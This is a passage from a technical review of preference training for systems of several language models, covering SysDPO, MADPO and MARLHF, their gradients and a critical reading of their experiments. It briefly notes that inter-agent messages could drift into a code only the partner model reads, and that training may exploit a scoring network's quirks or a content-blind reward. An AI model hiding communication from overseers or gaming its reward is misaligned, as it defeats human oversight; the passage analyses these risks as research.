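Here $s$ is the conversation so far, $\pi_I$ is the agent in training and $\pi_C$ is the partner. The theorem covers DPO and a family of related losses, and states that the trained agent chooses its suggestions as if they took effect unchanged. The policy it converges to is optimal for a world without the partner and does not depend on $\pi_C$. The argument combines a 2024 derivation, which treats DPO as a form of reinforcement learning over tokens, with a 2021 result that agents trained in the standard way ignore changes to their actions.

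Their example is a logic puzzle in which a group must turn over the smallest set of cards that tests a rule. The cards show D, A, 4 and 7, and the right choice is A and 7. An agent correctly advises turning over an odd number but doesn't mention that the 4 should not be turned over. The group, which had already chosen A and 4, adds the 7 and gets the puzzle wrong.

The experiments support the theorem only weakly. Nath and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B advisers with several methods and placed them in groups played by GPT-4o-mini. In one condition, they told the group members to acknowledge the advice but not act on it. Groups with the DPO adviser solved the card puzzle 41.8% of the time normally and 42.8% of the time in that condition. Their partial-credit score fell slightly, from 0.83 to 0.79. In a second task, working out the weights of some blocks, the share of false beliefs in groups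 with the DPO adviser fell from 16.6% normally to 8.4% in that condition. An adviser trained with FAAF, a loss designed for resolving disagreements, did better on the card puzzle in both conditions (48.5% and 52.6%). But FAAF differs from DPO in more than its treatment of partners, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the better results.

The result also depends on what the judge compares. If people judged the hints themselves and found hint 0 better written, DPO would move A towards hint 0 whatever B did with it, and the preferred answer's probability would fall from 0.6 towards 0.4. In SysDPO-Direct the labels reflect B's behaviour because they come from final outputs, after B has acted on the hint. Nath and colleagues' labels partly reflected the simulated partner's behaviour, because the partner replied to each suggestion before scoring it.

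However, the labels reflect the partner's behaviour when the data was recorded. If B's reading of the hints reversed during training, so that it did better after hint 0, a fixed dataset would still push A towards hint 1.

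## Training when the messages were not recorded

SysDPO-Direct needs the messages from both runs, but most preference datasets contain only a request, a better answer and a worse one. Usually no messages existed, because a person or a single model wrote each answer. Wang and colleagues mention generating a message that could have led to each recorded answer, but reject this because it would take a lot of computation and probably give poor messages. In their alternative, SysDPO-Sampling, the current Agent A writes a few messages for each request, and the program computes how likely Agent B is to give each recorded answer after reading each message.

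### A sum over every possible message

Without a recorded message, the probability of a final output has to count every message that could have come before it:

$$p(z\mid x)=\sum_y p_A(y\mid x)\,p_B(z\mid x,y)$$

In the hint example, this sum has only two terms. For 50-token messages it has $10^{250}$ terms, and B would have to process each message separately. The DPO loss requires computing the sum four times, for the winner and the loser under both the trained system and the reference.

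SysDPO-Sampling keeps only $k$ messages, $y_1,\dots,y_k$:

$$Q(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_A(y_i\mid x)\,p_B(z\mid x,y_i)$$

Let $\bar Q$ be the same sum, over the same messages, with the reference models' probabilities. The loss is

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(\beta M)\right],\qquad M=\log\frac{Q(z^w)}{\bar Q(z^w)}-\log\frac{Q(z^l)}{\bar Q(z^l)}$$

Wang and colleagues want messages that are probable, since these contribute most to the sum, and distinct, since a repeated message adds nothing new. To find them, they use diverse beam search, which Ashwin Vijayakumar and colleagues published in 2016. Ordinary beam search builds several texts in parallel, extending each by one token at a time and keeping the few extensions with the highest probability. These often differ by only a word or two. The diverse version splits the texts into groups and lowers the score of any extension that resembles what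 earlier groups have chosen. Wang and colleagues used one group per message and a penalty of 20. Subtracting 20 from a log-probability divides the probability by about 500 million, which practically rules out the first group's choices for the second group.

The method is slow because the program generates new messages after each update. B has to score both recorded answers after each of the $k$ messages, and the program can't compute the reference probabilities in advance because the messages keep changing. Training two 1.8-billion-parameter agents with LoRA and two messages per request took about 30 hours on one H200 GPU.

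The method also needs actual probabilities. For a diffusion model, only an approximate log-ratio is available, and it cannot be used inside a sum, so Wang and colleagues did not apply SysDPO-Sampling to image generation.

### Which message gets the credit

The derivative of the log of a sum is the sum of the terms' derivatives divided by the sum itself, and the derivative of each term is the term times the derivative of its log. So

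$$\nabla\log Q(z)=\sum_i \omega_i(z)\Big[\nabla\log p_A(y_i\mid x)+\nabla\log p_B(z\mid x,y_i)\Big],\qquad \omega_i(z)=\frac{p_A(y_i\mid x)\,p_B(z\mid x,y_i)}{Q(z)}$$

The weight $\omega_i(z)$ is message $i$'s share of the sum. If the list contained every possible message, it would be the probability that A had sent $y_i$, given the final output $z$.

B's term appears once for the winner and once for the loser, each with its own shares. In A's gradient the two merge:

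$$\nabla_{\theta_A}L=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta M)\sum_i\big(\omega_i(z^w)-\omega_i(z^l)\big)\nabla\log p_A(y_i\mid x)\Big]$$

Training makes a message more likely if its share is larger under the preferred answer than under the rejected one. In the hint example, hint 1 has a share of 0.40/0.60 = 2/3 under the preferred answer and 0.10/0.40 = 1/4 under the rejected one. The difference is 5/12 for hint 1 and −5/12 for hint 0. The derivatives of their log-probabilities with respect to $a$ are 0.5 and −0.5, respectively. Multiplying each difference by the matching derivative and adding the products gives 5/12. With $\beta=1$ and a starting weight of 0.5, the derivative of the loss with respect to $a$ is about −0.21.

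Every pair here gives −0.21 directly, because the sum includes both hints in proportion to how likely each was. SysDPO-Direct gave that number only as an average over four kinds of pair. The derivatives for $b_1$ and $b_0$ also match the earlier averages. After the first step, the two methods give different results because SysDPO-Direct computes each pair's weight from the particular messages in it.

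The shares add up to 1, so with two messages A's gradient is a single number times $\nabla\log p_A(y_1\mid x)-\nabla\log p_A(y_2\mid x)$. This has the form of a DPO update on the two messages, although nobody compared them. The update treats message 1 as the preferred one if B's odds of writing the better answer rather than the worse one are higher after message 1 than after message 2. These odds come from B's current parameters, so A's updates follow any change in how B responds to the messages, whereas labels on recorded messages stay fixed. With only one message, both shares are 1 and A's gradient is zero.

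The exact version of this loss also treats the reference differently, because it depends only on the probabilities of final outputs. It limits how far those move from the reference but puts no limit on the messages. Suppose again that B is frozen and that $e^{r/\beta}$ is 3 for answer 1 and 1 for answer 0. SysDPO-Direct then makes A send hint 1 with probability 0.60, which gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.64. The exact version has its lowest loss where the preferred answer has probability 0.82. A can't reach that by changing its hints alone, so training keeps pushing it towards sending hint 1 every time, which gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.80. With real text, the lack of a limit on messages could let them drift into a code that only B can read, the same risk as with the captioning networks of 2019.

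### What the short list leaves out

Each less probable message contributes little to the sum, which is how Wang and colleagues justify the short list, but there are a great many such messages. If A gives no token a probability above 0.9, a 50-token message can have a probability of at most about 0.5%, so two messages cover at most about 1% of the total probability. Wang and colleagues note in the June 2025 version of the paper that adding distinct messages eventually makes the sum exact, but no feasible number of messages comes close to that.

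Leaving out messages can only make a sum smaller, so $Q(z)$ is a lower bound on the true probability. But the loss contains ratios of these sums, and a ratio of lower bounds can be too large or too small. Suppose training raises B's probability of the preferred answer after hint 1 from 0.8 to 0.9 and changes nothing else. The true margin $M$ rises from 0 to 0.21. The estimate of $M$ after training is 0.81 if the list has only hint 1, and 0 if it has only hint 0.

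The loser's sum is more worrying. Training pushes $Q(z^l)$ down, but the true probability can stay high even when this lower bound is near zero, because the system may still reach the bad answer through messages that are not on the list. Drawing fresh messages after each update reduces this problem, since the list will then include messages that A comes to favour.

Summing over only the messages found by beam search also introduces a discontinuity. Beam search selects the highest-scoring tokens, so a small change in A's parameters can abruptly change the list of messages, just as it can change the output of greedy decoding. The gradient is computed as if the list were fixed, so an update can lower the loss on the old messages but leave it higher on the new ones. The full sum avoids this problem because it always includes every possible message.

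Often one message takes nearly all the weight. If the logs of two terms are −100 and −105, the first message's share is $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or 99.3%. A gap of 5 is small for texts of up to 256 tokens, the limit Wang and colleagues used, and the diversity penalty tends to widen it by pushing the second message away from A's most probable wording. Suppose the gap is 5 under the loser but only 3 under the winner, because the second message is more useful to B for producing the winner. The first message's share then falls from 0.993 to 0.953, a difference of 0.04. If A had given both messages equal probability, the same shift of 2 from B would have moved the share from 0.50 to 0.12, and A's update would have been nine times as large.

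### Messages drawn at random

Monte Carlo sampling is the obvious alternative to beam search. The program draws $k$ messages from A at random and estimates the likelihood as a plain average:

$$p(z\mid x)\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k p_B(z\mid x,y_i)$$

The average leaves out $p_A$ because probable messages already turn up more often, so multiplying by $p_A$ would count it twice. If A sends hint 1 with probability 0.9 and B is unchanged, the true odds of the preferred answer are 0.76 to 0.24, or 3.2. Double counting weights the hints by 0.81 and 0.01 on average, which gives odds of 3.9.

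Training A with the plain average takes two adjustments. First, A's parameters no longer appear in the formula, so the program multiplies each term by $p_A(y_i\mid x)/q(y_i\mid x)$, where $q$ is a copy of the current A that it treats as a constant. The ratio equals 1, but its derivative is $\nabla\log p_A$. Each message's share then becomes $p_B(z\mid x,y_i)/\sum_j p_B(z\mid x,y_j)$, so differences in A's probabilities no longer dominate the shares. Second, each term in the reference sum must be multiplied by $\bar p_A(y_i\mid x)/q(y_i\mid x)$, because its messages came from the trained agent.

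Wang and colleagues compared diverse beam search with random (Monte Carlo) draws, but it is unclear from their paper which formula they used for the draws. They write that they sample the messages from A and "use them to compute the loss", and the only loss they give weights every message by its probability. If they used that loss, their Monte Carlo results count each message's probability twice, once in the sampling and once in the loss.

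They measured how often a GPT-4 Turbo judge preferred the trained system's answer to that of the same two models before training:

| Messages per request | Diverse beam search | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.5% | 66.8% |
| 3 | – | 67.0% |
| 4 | 68.2% | 66.7% |
| 5 | – | 66.0% |

I would not conclude from this table that beam search is better than Monte Carlo. The test set has only 193 items, so a win rate of 68% has a standard error of about 3.4 points if each item is a simple win or loss, and the largest gap in the table is 2.5 points. The noise in a comparison is probably somewhat smaller, because all the systems answered the same questions and the judge seems to have given fractional scores (no whole number of wins out of 193 comes to 68.5%). Both beam search results are above all four Monte Carlo results, which would happen by chance one time in 15. But the paper's main results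 give 66.4% for what looks like the same two-message beam search set-up, so repeating a run may change the figure as much as changing the method does.

Beam search might work better than random draws because it returns messages that differ. For a question about a film plot, two random draws from A both gave the answer "Haymitch Abernathy". A learns nothing from two identical messages, because they act as a single message. Beam search returned a wrong answer and a refusal to answer, which A can learn something from. But more diverse messages can be less accurate. When A was asked to describe a restaurant with prices of £20–25, its second beam search message gave them as £18–22.

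Wang and colleagues also tried generating four messages and keeping the two that led B to assign the recorded output the highest and lowest probability. Performance was similar and fluctuated slightly more during training. Performance changed little across all these choices, which might mean that two messages are enough. It could equally mean that A's training matters little in this test, where B receives the request and both agents decode greedily, so that a change in A has an effect only if it changes A's most likely token.

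### The coreset argument

Wang and colleagues explain why a few well-chosen messages could suffice by treating the choice as a coreset problem, the task of finding a small subset that represents a large set. For each message $y$, let $v_y$ be the vector of values $p_A(y\mid x)\,p_B(z\mid x,y)$ over all outputs $z$. They measure a subset's error by comparing its average $v_y$ with the average over all messages. By the approximate Carathéodory theorem, if no $v_y$ has norm greater than $D$, some subset of $k$ messages has an error of order $D/\sqrt{k}$.

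The theorem guarantees that a good subset exists, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the error of diverse beam search is unknown. A more basic problem is that the average over all messages is practically zero, because it divides a total probability of at most 1 by $10^{250}$. The subset that comes closest to this average therefore consists of messages A would almost never send, whereas beam search looks for messages A is likely to send.

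The argument works better if the average weights each message by $p_A$, because that average equals $p(z\mid x)$. There are then $k$ messages whose plain average is within about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of it. But the error from random draws also shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the rate gives no reason to prefer a clever selection. The bound is also on the absolute error, while the loss uses logarithms and so depends on the relative error. For an answer with probability $e^{-100}$, a bound of 0.5 on the absolute error is useless.

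### Reasoning text as an unobserved message

A similar sum appears in the training of a single reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought, or trace, before its answer. The trace corresponds to the message, and one model is both A and B. Since 2025 several groups have treated the trace as a latent variable, meaning one that influences the result but is not in the data. Most train on known correct answers instead of preference pairs, so they only need to raise one likelihood. A lower bound on that likelihood is then a sound objective, because the likelihood is always at least as high as the bound.

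*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws $n$ traces from the model and maximises the log of the plain average of the correct answer's probability across them. It does account for the samples' dependence on the parameters, by adding a score-function term that rewards each trace according to how much it raises the log of the average. On mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 models, four traces worked better than a version of the bound that uses one trace at a time, and came close to reinforcement learning with an answer checker on held-out questions. As $n$ increased from 1 to 8, the model improved more for the same distance from the reference model. Extra samples helped more clearly here than in SysDPO-Sampling. In a related approach, *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) rewards each trace with an average of the probabilities that the model then gives to the correct answer's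 tokens.

All these methods use the exact probability of the recorded answer, so the model doesn't have to generate that answer during training. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps explain why this matters. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, reinforcement learning follows the gradient of $p$, while maximum likelihood follows the gradient of $\log p$, which is $1/p$ times as large. *RL2ML* (2026) gives the expansion behind the first paper's method, $\log p=-\sum_{k\ge1}(1-p)^k/k$. With $N$ attempts, averaging the score over the successful ones yields the gradient of the first $N$ terms, which replaces the factor $1/p$ with $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$. At $p=0.6$ and $N=4$, the factor is 1.62 instead of 1.67. At $p=10^{-6}$, it is 4 instead of a million, and the probability of a recorded answer of several hundred tokens is usually far lower than $10^{-6}$.

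Exact answer probabilities don't help if none of the traces leads close to the answer. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) describes this problem for hard questions, and adds that even a correct trace can score badly if it leads to a different wording of the answer. SysDPO-Sampling has the same weakness, because A writes its messages without seeing the recorded answers, which came from another source. One remedy is to draw traces from a model that also sees the answer, which is similar to the backward generation that Wang and colleagues rejected.

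Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, train such a model and correct for its advantage. They divide each trace's probability under the ordinary model by its probability under the model that saw the answer. Apart from this division, their gradient has the same share-weighted form as SysDPO-Sampling's. For traces of thousands of tokens, the ratio varies too much to be useful, so they take its $n$-th root, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the trace. This introduces some bias but stops one trace from taking all the weight. For example, a gap of 5 between the log-ratios of two 250-token texts shrinks to 0.02, and the shares become 50.5% and 49.5% if all else is equal. Applying this method to preferences would probably require separate messages for the winner and the loser, because a message written with one answer in view is weak evidence of how the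 system would reach the other.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, do train on preferences. They call the DPO loss on the full sum over traces the statistically correct objective, and intractable. The usual substitute puts the one recorded trace into the loss, which is SysDPO-Direct with a single model in both roles. Its gradient is noisy because traces are long and vary a lot. Their method, BVPO, mixes it with the gradient from a second set of pairs in which the model answered with an empty trace:

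$$g=\alpha\,g_{\text{trace}}+(1-\alpha)\,g_{\text{empty}}$$

This multiplies the variance from sampling traces by $\alpha^2$, but adds bias because the second term leaves out the reasoning. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for the best $\alpha$. It contains the true gradient of the full sum, which nobody can compute, so in practice $\alpha$ has to be tuned.

The experiments covered three reasoning models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests. BVPO had a win rate of 26.1%, compared with 18.3% for ordinary DPO, on a model with 7 billion parameters, and 50.6% compared with 48.9% on a stronger model with 8 billion. Part of the gain could come from the pairs with empty traces, which BVPO adds to the training data. BVPO would also help less with two agents that have separate weights. B could learn from pairs in which it answered without a message, but those pairs contain nothing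 that A wrote, so they would shrink A's gradient without making it less noisy relative to its size.

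## Experiments with joint preference training

Two research groups have tested a joint preference loss on real models. Wang and colleagues trained a caption writer together with an image generator. They also trained two language models together, with the second revising the first one's answer. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of language models that work side by side. In both studies, programs or other models scored the results, not human judges.

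### Captions and pictures

The first experiment used requests like the one for the angry cats. Each asked for three pictures in which one attribute of a scene, such as brightness or coldness, increases from picture to picture. GPT-4 wrote the requests, Llama-3-8B wrote the captions and Stable Diffusion XL drew the pictures. The system answered each request four times, which gives six pairs of runs per request.

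To label the pairs, Wang and colleagues used a network that rates how strongly a picture shows an attribute, from 0 to 1. If the three pictures have ratings $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the score of the sequence is

$$q=(a_3-a_1)-\left|a_2-\frac{a_1+a_3}{2}\right|$$

The first term rewards a rise in rating from the first picture to the last, and the second penalises a middle rating that is not halfway between the two. The run with the higher score wins, but a sequence with its last two pictures in the wrong order can beat a correct one. For example, ratings of 0, 1 and 0.9 score 0.35, while ratings of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.2.

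They trained the system with SysDPO-Direct and measured the average score and the share of sequences in the right order:

| System | Average score | Right order |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.20 | 32% |
| Best of four untrained runs | 0.16 | 67% |
| Only the image generator trained | −0.03 | 38% |
| Only the language model trained | 0.23 | 65% |
| Both trained | 0.25 | 73% |

Most of the improvement came from training the language model. Training it alone raised the average score by 0.43, and training both models raised it by 0.45. The labels were based on this score, so it measures the effect of training more directly than the share in the right order does. Also training the image generator added eight points to that share, but Wang and colleagues do not give the number of test requests, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain is noise. With 200 requests, for example, a gap of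 that size would have a standard error of 4.6 points. The first version of the paper also reported 70% for joint training and 35% for the image generator alone, each three points lower than the later figure.

The image generator's result is weak because it receives one caption at a time. It can learn to draw a given caption more faithfully, but it cannot make up for captions that are too similar.

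Picking the best of four runs did slightly better on order than training the language model alone (67% against 65%), but worse on the average score. It needs no training, but every request takes four times as much generation and a scoring program. If every request had the same 32% chance of success, four independent runs would include a correct sequence 79% of the time. The measured 67% is lower, probably because some requests are much harder than others and the highest-scoring run is not always in the right order.

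In one example, a request for a lake with increasing ice led, before training, to captions for a lake without ice, one with a thin layer and one frozen over, but the first two pictures showed no clear progression. After training, the captions for a similar request described a lake in summer, a lake in autumn with "no ice yet" and a lake under thick ice. Wang and colleagues report that the ice in these pictures increased smoothly, even though the second caption asks for no more ice than the first. Someone who judged only the captions would probably have preferred the set from before training.

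The experiment has two further weaknesses. The network that labelled the training pairs also scored the final system, so part of the gain could come from learning that network's quirks. The comparison of the system before and after training may also involve two different image generators. Wang and colleagues describe the untrained system that scored 32% as Llama-3-8B with Stable Diffusion XL, which also generated the images in the training pairs. But the generator they trained was the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the trained systems may have used it. Comparing the three trained systems with one another is safer.

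The size of the dataset is also unclear. Wang and colleagues report 40 attributes, 250 requests per attribute and six pairs per request, which comes to 60,000 pairs, but they give the total as 6,000. That total would fit 25 requests per attribute. Either total is large enough for this kind of training, so the discrepancy matters mainly to anyone who wants to repeat the experiment.

### A model that revises another model's answer

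The second experiment used two copies of Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small language model from Alibaba, with separate weights. Agent A answered a question, and Agent B read the question and A's answer and wrote the final output. The training data, a public preference dataset released by Intel, contained no messages between agents, so Wang and colleagues used SysDPO-Sampling with two messages per question.

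They compared joint training with three alternatives: prompting the two untrained models to work together, training each model separately with ordinary DPO on the same dataset, and training one agent on the joint loss while the other stays frozen. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compared each system's outputs with the dataset's better answers and with the outputs of the untrained pair:

| System | Wins against the dataset's better answers | Wins against the untrained pair |
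|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair | 12.8% | – |
| Trained separately | 16.6% | 57.3% |
| Only A trained, inside the system | 16.0% | 60.4% |
| Only B trained, inside the system | 18.1% | 63.9% |
| Both trained jointly | 19.8% | 66.4% |

With 193 test questions, a win rate of 66.4% is more than four standard errors above 50%, so joint training clearly improved the system. The evidence that joint training is better than separate training is weaker. The difference in the first column is 3.2 points, or about six questions. In the second column it is 9.1 points, with a standard error of about 4.9 if we treat the two results as independent. Joint training came first in both columns, and I'd guess the advantage is real, but its size is very uncertain.

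The cause of the advantage is also unclear. Training only B inside the system did better than training both models separately, perhaps just because B practised on prompts that contain A's answers, as its prompts will in use. If so, a programmer could get much of the benefit by freezing A, generating its answers once and training B with ordinary DPO. Training A as well added only 1.7 and 2.5 points over training B alone.

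The agents also learned at different speeds. When Wang and colleagues trained only A, performance peaked at around step 10 and then fluctuated. It peaked at around step 40 when they trained only B, and at around step 55 when they trained both. Performance then declined slightly in all three runs. They attribute the decline to overoptimisation, a known problem when DPO runs for too long, especially in small models. If they chose the stopping point using the same 193 questions, the reported win rates are slightly too high.

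The size that Wang and colleagues give for the Intel dataset, 129,000 instructions, also looks wrong. Argilla, a maker of software for building datasets, loads the same dataset in a tutorial and gets 12,859 pairs, so the number in the paper is probably ten times too large. Based on the step counts above and 128 pairs per step, joint training reached its peak after about 7,000 pairs, which is just over half of the smaller dataset but would be only 5% of the larger one.

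Wang and colleagues also trained a system of three models, in which two answer the question independently and a third combines their answers. With the training settings unchanged, the trained system beat the untrained one 58% of the time. This is lower than the 66.4% for two models, although three untrained models may be harder to beat than two. Wang and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the method extends to larger systems, but a single result just above 50% is weak evidence of how the method scales.

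Neither experiment includes a reinforcement learning baseline. Wang and colleagues did not compare the pair of 1.8-billion-parameter models with one such model trained with DPO, or with a single model of twice the size. They also did not compare SysDPO-Direct with SysDPO-Sampling on the same task.

### Collecting new pairs during training

Liu and colleagues fill some of these gaps in a September 2026 paper. They compare a DPO loss with reinforcement learning, include single-model baselines, and collect new preference pairs during training. Each round of their procedure has four steps.

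1. The agents run on a task. A second system, the comparator, runs on the same task. In the first round the comparator is the agents themselves, and later it is by default a copy of the current agents.
2. A scripted reward function scores both runs, and the one with the higher score becomes the winner. Ties are thrown away. This continues until there are 20 pairs.
3. The four pairs whose winners have the highest scores go into a buffer.
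4. The agents train on pairs from the buffer, and the next round begins.

MADPO and MARLHF differ only in the fourth step. MADPO minimises the same loss as SysDPO-Direct. MARLHF uses the two stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback. It first fits a reward model to the pairs, then freezes that model and has the agents produce four new runs per task. Training makes a run's tokens more likely if its predicted reward is above the average of the four and less likely if it is below, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference models. MARLHF therefore generates new text at every update, while MADPO generates text only when it collects pairs. On comparable hardware, MADPO took 7 hours on the summarising task and MARLHF took 15. On the programming task, they took 2 and 3 hours respectively.

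The third step picks the four best pairs using the winners' actual scores, which people do not supply when they only say which of two outputs is better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest substituting a learned reward model or some other measure, but their main results rely on the true scores.

### Four tasks for two agents

In the decentralised setting, two agents write at the same time without seeing each other's text, and a program merges their outputs. In the centralised one, a single coordinator with about as many parameters as the two agents together writes both parts. The four tasks are:

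- Summaries: two agents with 1.7 billion parameters each summarise a post from the website Reddit. One writes a short version and the other a detailed one.
- Coding: two agents with 3 billion parameters write a Python program. One writes a helper function, and the other writes the main function, which should call the helper.
- Tool calls: two agents with 4 billion parameters divide up the function calls that a request needs.
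- Travel: two agents with 4 billion parameters plan a trip of up to five days. One handles the route, transport and accommodation, and the other handles meals and sights.

The table shows a quality score for the summaries and pass rates for the other tasks, all in per cent and averaged over five training runs. A travel plan passes if it makes sense, for example if each restaurant is in the city where the travellers are that day.

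| System | Summaries | Coding | Tool calls | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, untrained | 30.3 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 71.3 |
| One model, DPO | 88.0 | 44.2 | 49.2 | 59.8 |
| One model, reward model and reinforcement learning | 79.4 | 65.0 | 48.3 | 75.6 |
| Two agents, untrained | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| Two agents, MADPO | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| Two agents, MARLHF | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
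| Two agents, reinforcement learning on the scripted reward | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |
| Coordinator, MADPO | 87.4 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 73.6 |
| Coordinator, MARLHF | 92.0 | 64.4 | 38.5 | 76.4 |

With two agents, MADPO did better than MARLHF on summaries, slightly worse on coding, and worse on tool calls and travel planning. It made the agents far worse at travel planning than they were before training. None of their plans met the user's budget and stated wishes, compared with 13.1% after MARLHF and 8.3% before training.

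MADPO's best result is less impressive than it looks, because the reward for summaries ignores the content of the post. Half of the reward depends on whether the second summary is between 1.6 and 3.2 times as long as the first and uses at least twice as many different words. The rest depends on a minimum length, shared vocabulary and the number of transition words such as "however". The two agents hardly need to coordinate, because the prompts already tell one to be brief and the other to be detailed, so each can learn a suitable length by itself.

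The test sets for the other tasks are tiny, with 16 coding problems, 40 requests for tool calls and 22 trips. One coding problem is worth more than six points, so the 2.2-point gap between MADPO and MARLHF on coding doesn't show that either is better. Averaging over five runs reduces the noise from training but not the noise from the choice of problems. The 29-point gap on travel is much too large to be due to the choice of trips.

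For tool calls, using a team seems to reduce accuracy. An untrained single model got 47.5% right, more than twice the score of the best decentralised pair trained on preferences, and a single model trained by reinforcement learning on the scripted reward reached 56.3%. The untrained coordinator's advantage in information doesn't fully explain its lead over the preference-trained pair, since two agents trained on the scripted reward reached 43.8%. That result shows that a pair of smaller models can do this task fairly well, but the preference methods didn't train them to do so. The teams are faster, because each agent makes about one call while the single model makes about 2.4, and the agents can work in parallel.

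Liu and colleagues report that their methods exceed the strongest single model on coding and travel. Only the coordinator, which is itself one model, does so, and by just 0.8 points on each task.

### Fixed pairs, fresh pairs and stronger partners

SysDPO-Direct can train on a dataset collected once. To find out how much this hurts performance, Liu and colleagues gave each method 80 pairs from the untrained agents and kept the 16 best. For comparison, they collected 20 pairs in each of four rounds and kept the best four from each, so the amount of data was the same.

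| Method | Summaries | Coding | Tool calls | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| MADPO, fixed pairs | 87.1 | 23.0 | 3.1 | 46.8 |
| MADPO, new pairs each round | 88.7 | 58.5 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| MARLHF, fixed pairs | 70.9 | 46.4 | 7.5 | 63.6 |
| MARLHF, new pairs each round | 76.0 | 59.7 | 14.8 | 69.8 |

On coding, new pairs raised MADPO's pass rate from 23.0% to 58.5%. More striking is that training on fixed pairs left the agents worse than no training at all on three of the four tasks, and this happened with both methods. (The main results use a third scheme, which keeps older pairs but gives them less weight. It did best in most cases.)

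On coding, training ended with one agent writing the whole program and the other doing nothing useful, no matter how many fixed pairs Liu and colleagues added. They explain that the untrained model rarely cooperates, so its runs contain few examples of cooperation to learn from. On travel, more pairs helped up to about 100 and stopped helping beyond about 120. On summaries and tool calls, more data generally helped.

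These results are consistent with the success of Wang and colleagues with fixed data. Their datasets were hundreds of times larger than 16 pairs, and their untrained systems already did roughly the right thing. A fixed dataset can teach agents to choose among the behaviours it contains, but if the agents have to discover a new way of working together, somebody has to collect new runs once they start to find it.

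Another way to get better examples is to use a stronger comparator. Liu and colleagues tried models from the same family with two and four times as many parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model from another company. For MADPO the results were:

| Comparator | Summaries | Coding | Tool calls | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agents | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| Twice the size | 61.3 | 49.2 | 3.8 | 43.2 |
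| Four times the size | 71.8 | 49.8 | 21.9 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.6 | 65.7 | 22.7 | 47.4 |

Using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a stronger comparator made the summaries much worse and had mixed effects elsewhere. On the other three tasks, it improved MADPO's results by about six to seven points but changed MARLHF's by less than three. Liu and colleagues think small agents can't learn much from a stronger model's wins because they often cannot produce the same outputs. Likelihood displacement could also do a lot of harm here, because the agents would hardly ever write the winning text and the losing text is their own usual answer. Liu and colleagues did not measure this.

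The worst comparator for coding was a coordinator that wrote both functions itself. With it, decentralised MADPO fell to 16.5% and MARLHF to 20.3%. The coordinator could make its two functions fit together, but an agent that cannot see the other function can only learn to write half of such a program and can't ensure that the other half matches.

Adding agents also had mixed results. With three agents instead of two, MARLHF's score fell from 22.7% to 18.4% on tool calls and rose from 70.5% to 72.6% on travel. MADPO's scores changed little, and on tool calls it scored lower than three untrained agents (15.1% versus 17.5%).

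### Why MADPO does badly without communication

One possible explanation is the limit shown in the spelling example, where two agents could not learn to match from balanced comparisons. Tool calls have the same structure. Both agents get the same instructions, which tell them to handle the parts they feel most confident about. When a request needs two calls, either agent can make either call, as long as they don't both make the same one. If the data contain both divisions of labour equally often, the joint loss doesn't push either agent towards a particular call. Reinforcement learning can settle on one division by chance and then reinforce it, and MARLHF did do better than MADPO here.

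Nobody has tested this explanation, and some of the results count against it. DPO also reduced the single model's pass rate on travel, from 71.3% to 59.8%, and on coding, from 56.3% to 44.2%. A single model doesn't need to coordinate, so some of MADPO's poor results probably come from DPO itself, or from using it with so few pairs. The spelling example also implies that training should leave performance unchanged, but MADPO made the agents worse on travel. Liu and colleagues report that training on that task collapsed partway through, but they did not trace the cause.

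DeepSeek-V4-Pro's help on tool calls is consistent with either view. It may have supplied better examples, or it may have tended to divide the work in one way, which would unbalance the data and give the agents a convention to follow.

MADPO's score on tool calls rises from 15.6% to 48.3% when one model is given all the information, but the rise has little to do with the loss. The centralised coordinator replaces two 4-billion-parameter models with one 8-billion-parameter model, and a single untrained model of comparable size already scored 47.5%. The centralised results are therefore a poor test of the explanation. A proper test would keep the two small agents, the loss and the number of pairs, and let the second agent read the first one's calls before it writes. If the explanation is right, MADPO should then score about as well as MARLHF.

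That experiment would also test the most obvious use of SysDPO-Direct, a system in which one language model writes a message, another reads it, and a program has recorded both texts. Neither study tested this use. Wang and colleagues used SysDPO-Direct only with an image generator, and trained their two language models with SysDPO-Sampling. In Liu and colleagues' study, the decentralised agents send each other no messages, and the coordinator is a single model. The two studies do show that gradient descent on a joint preference loss can improve several models at once, sometimes by a lot, but can also make them worse when there is little data and no communication.

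### Related training methods from 2026

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of SysDPO as of late 2026. One would be useful, partly because Wang and colleagues report a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ for their language models, 80 to 200 times lower than the rates Liu and colleagues used. It is surprising that 55 steps at that rate changed the answers enough for a judge to prefer them two times out of three.

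A related method avoids the joint loss by comparing the messages themselves. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) trains a planner, which writes short descriptions of the next step, and an executor, which carries out each step. Training alternates between batches for the planner and batches for the executor. Each preference pair contains two candidates for the same step after the same earlier text, so the label applies only to that step, and neither agent gets credit for what the other wrote. The drawback is that every step must be judged. The method keeps only pairs in which one candidate is better by a clear margin, and it collects new pairs from time to time.

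### Better scores from agents that abandon their roles

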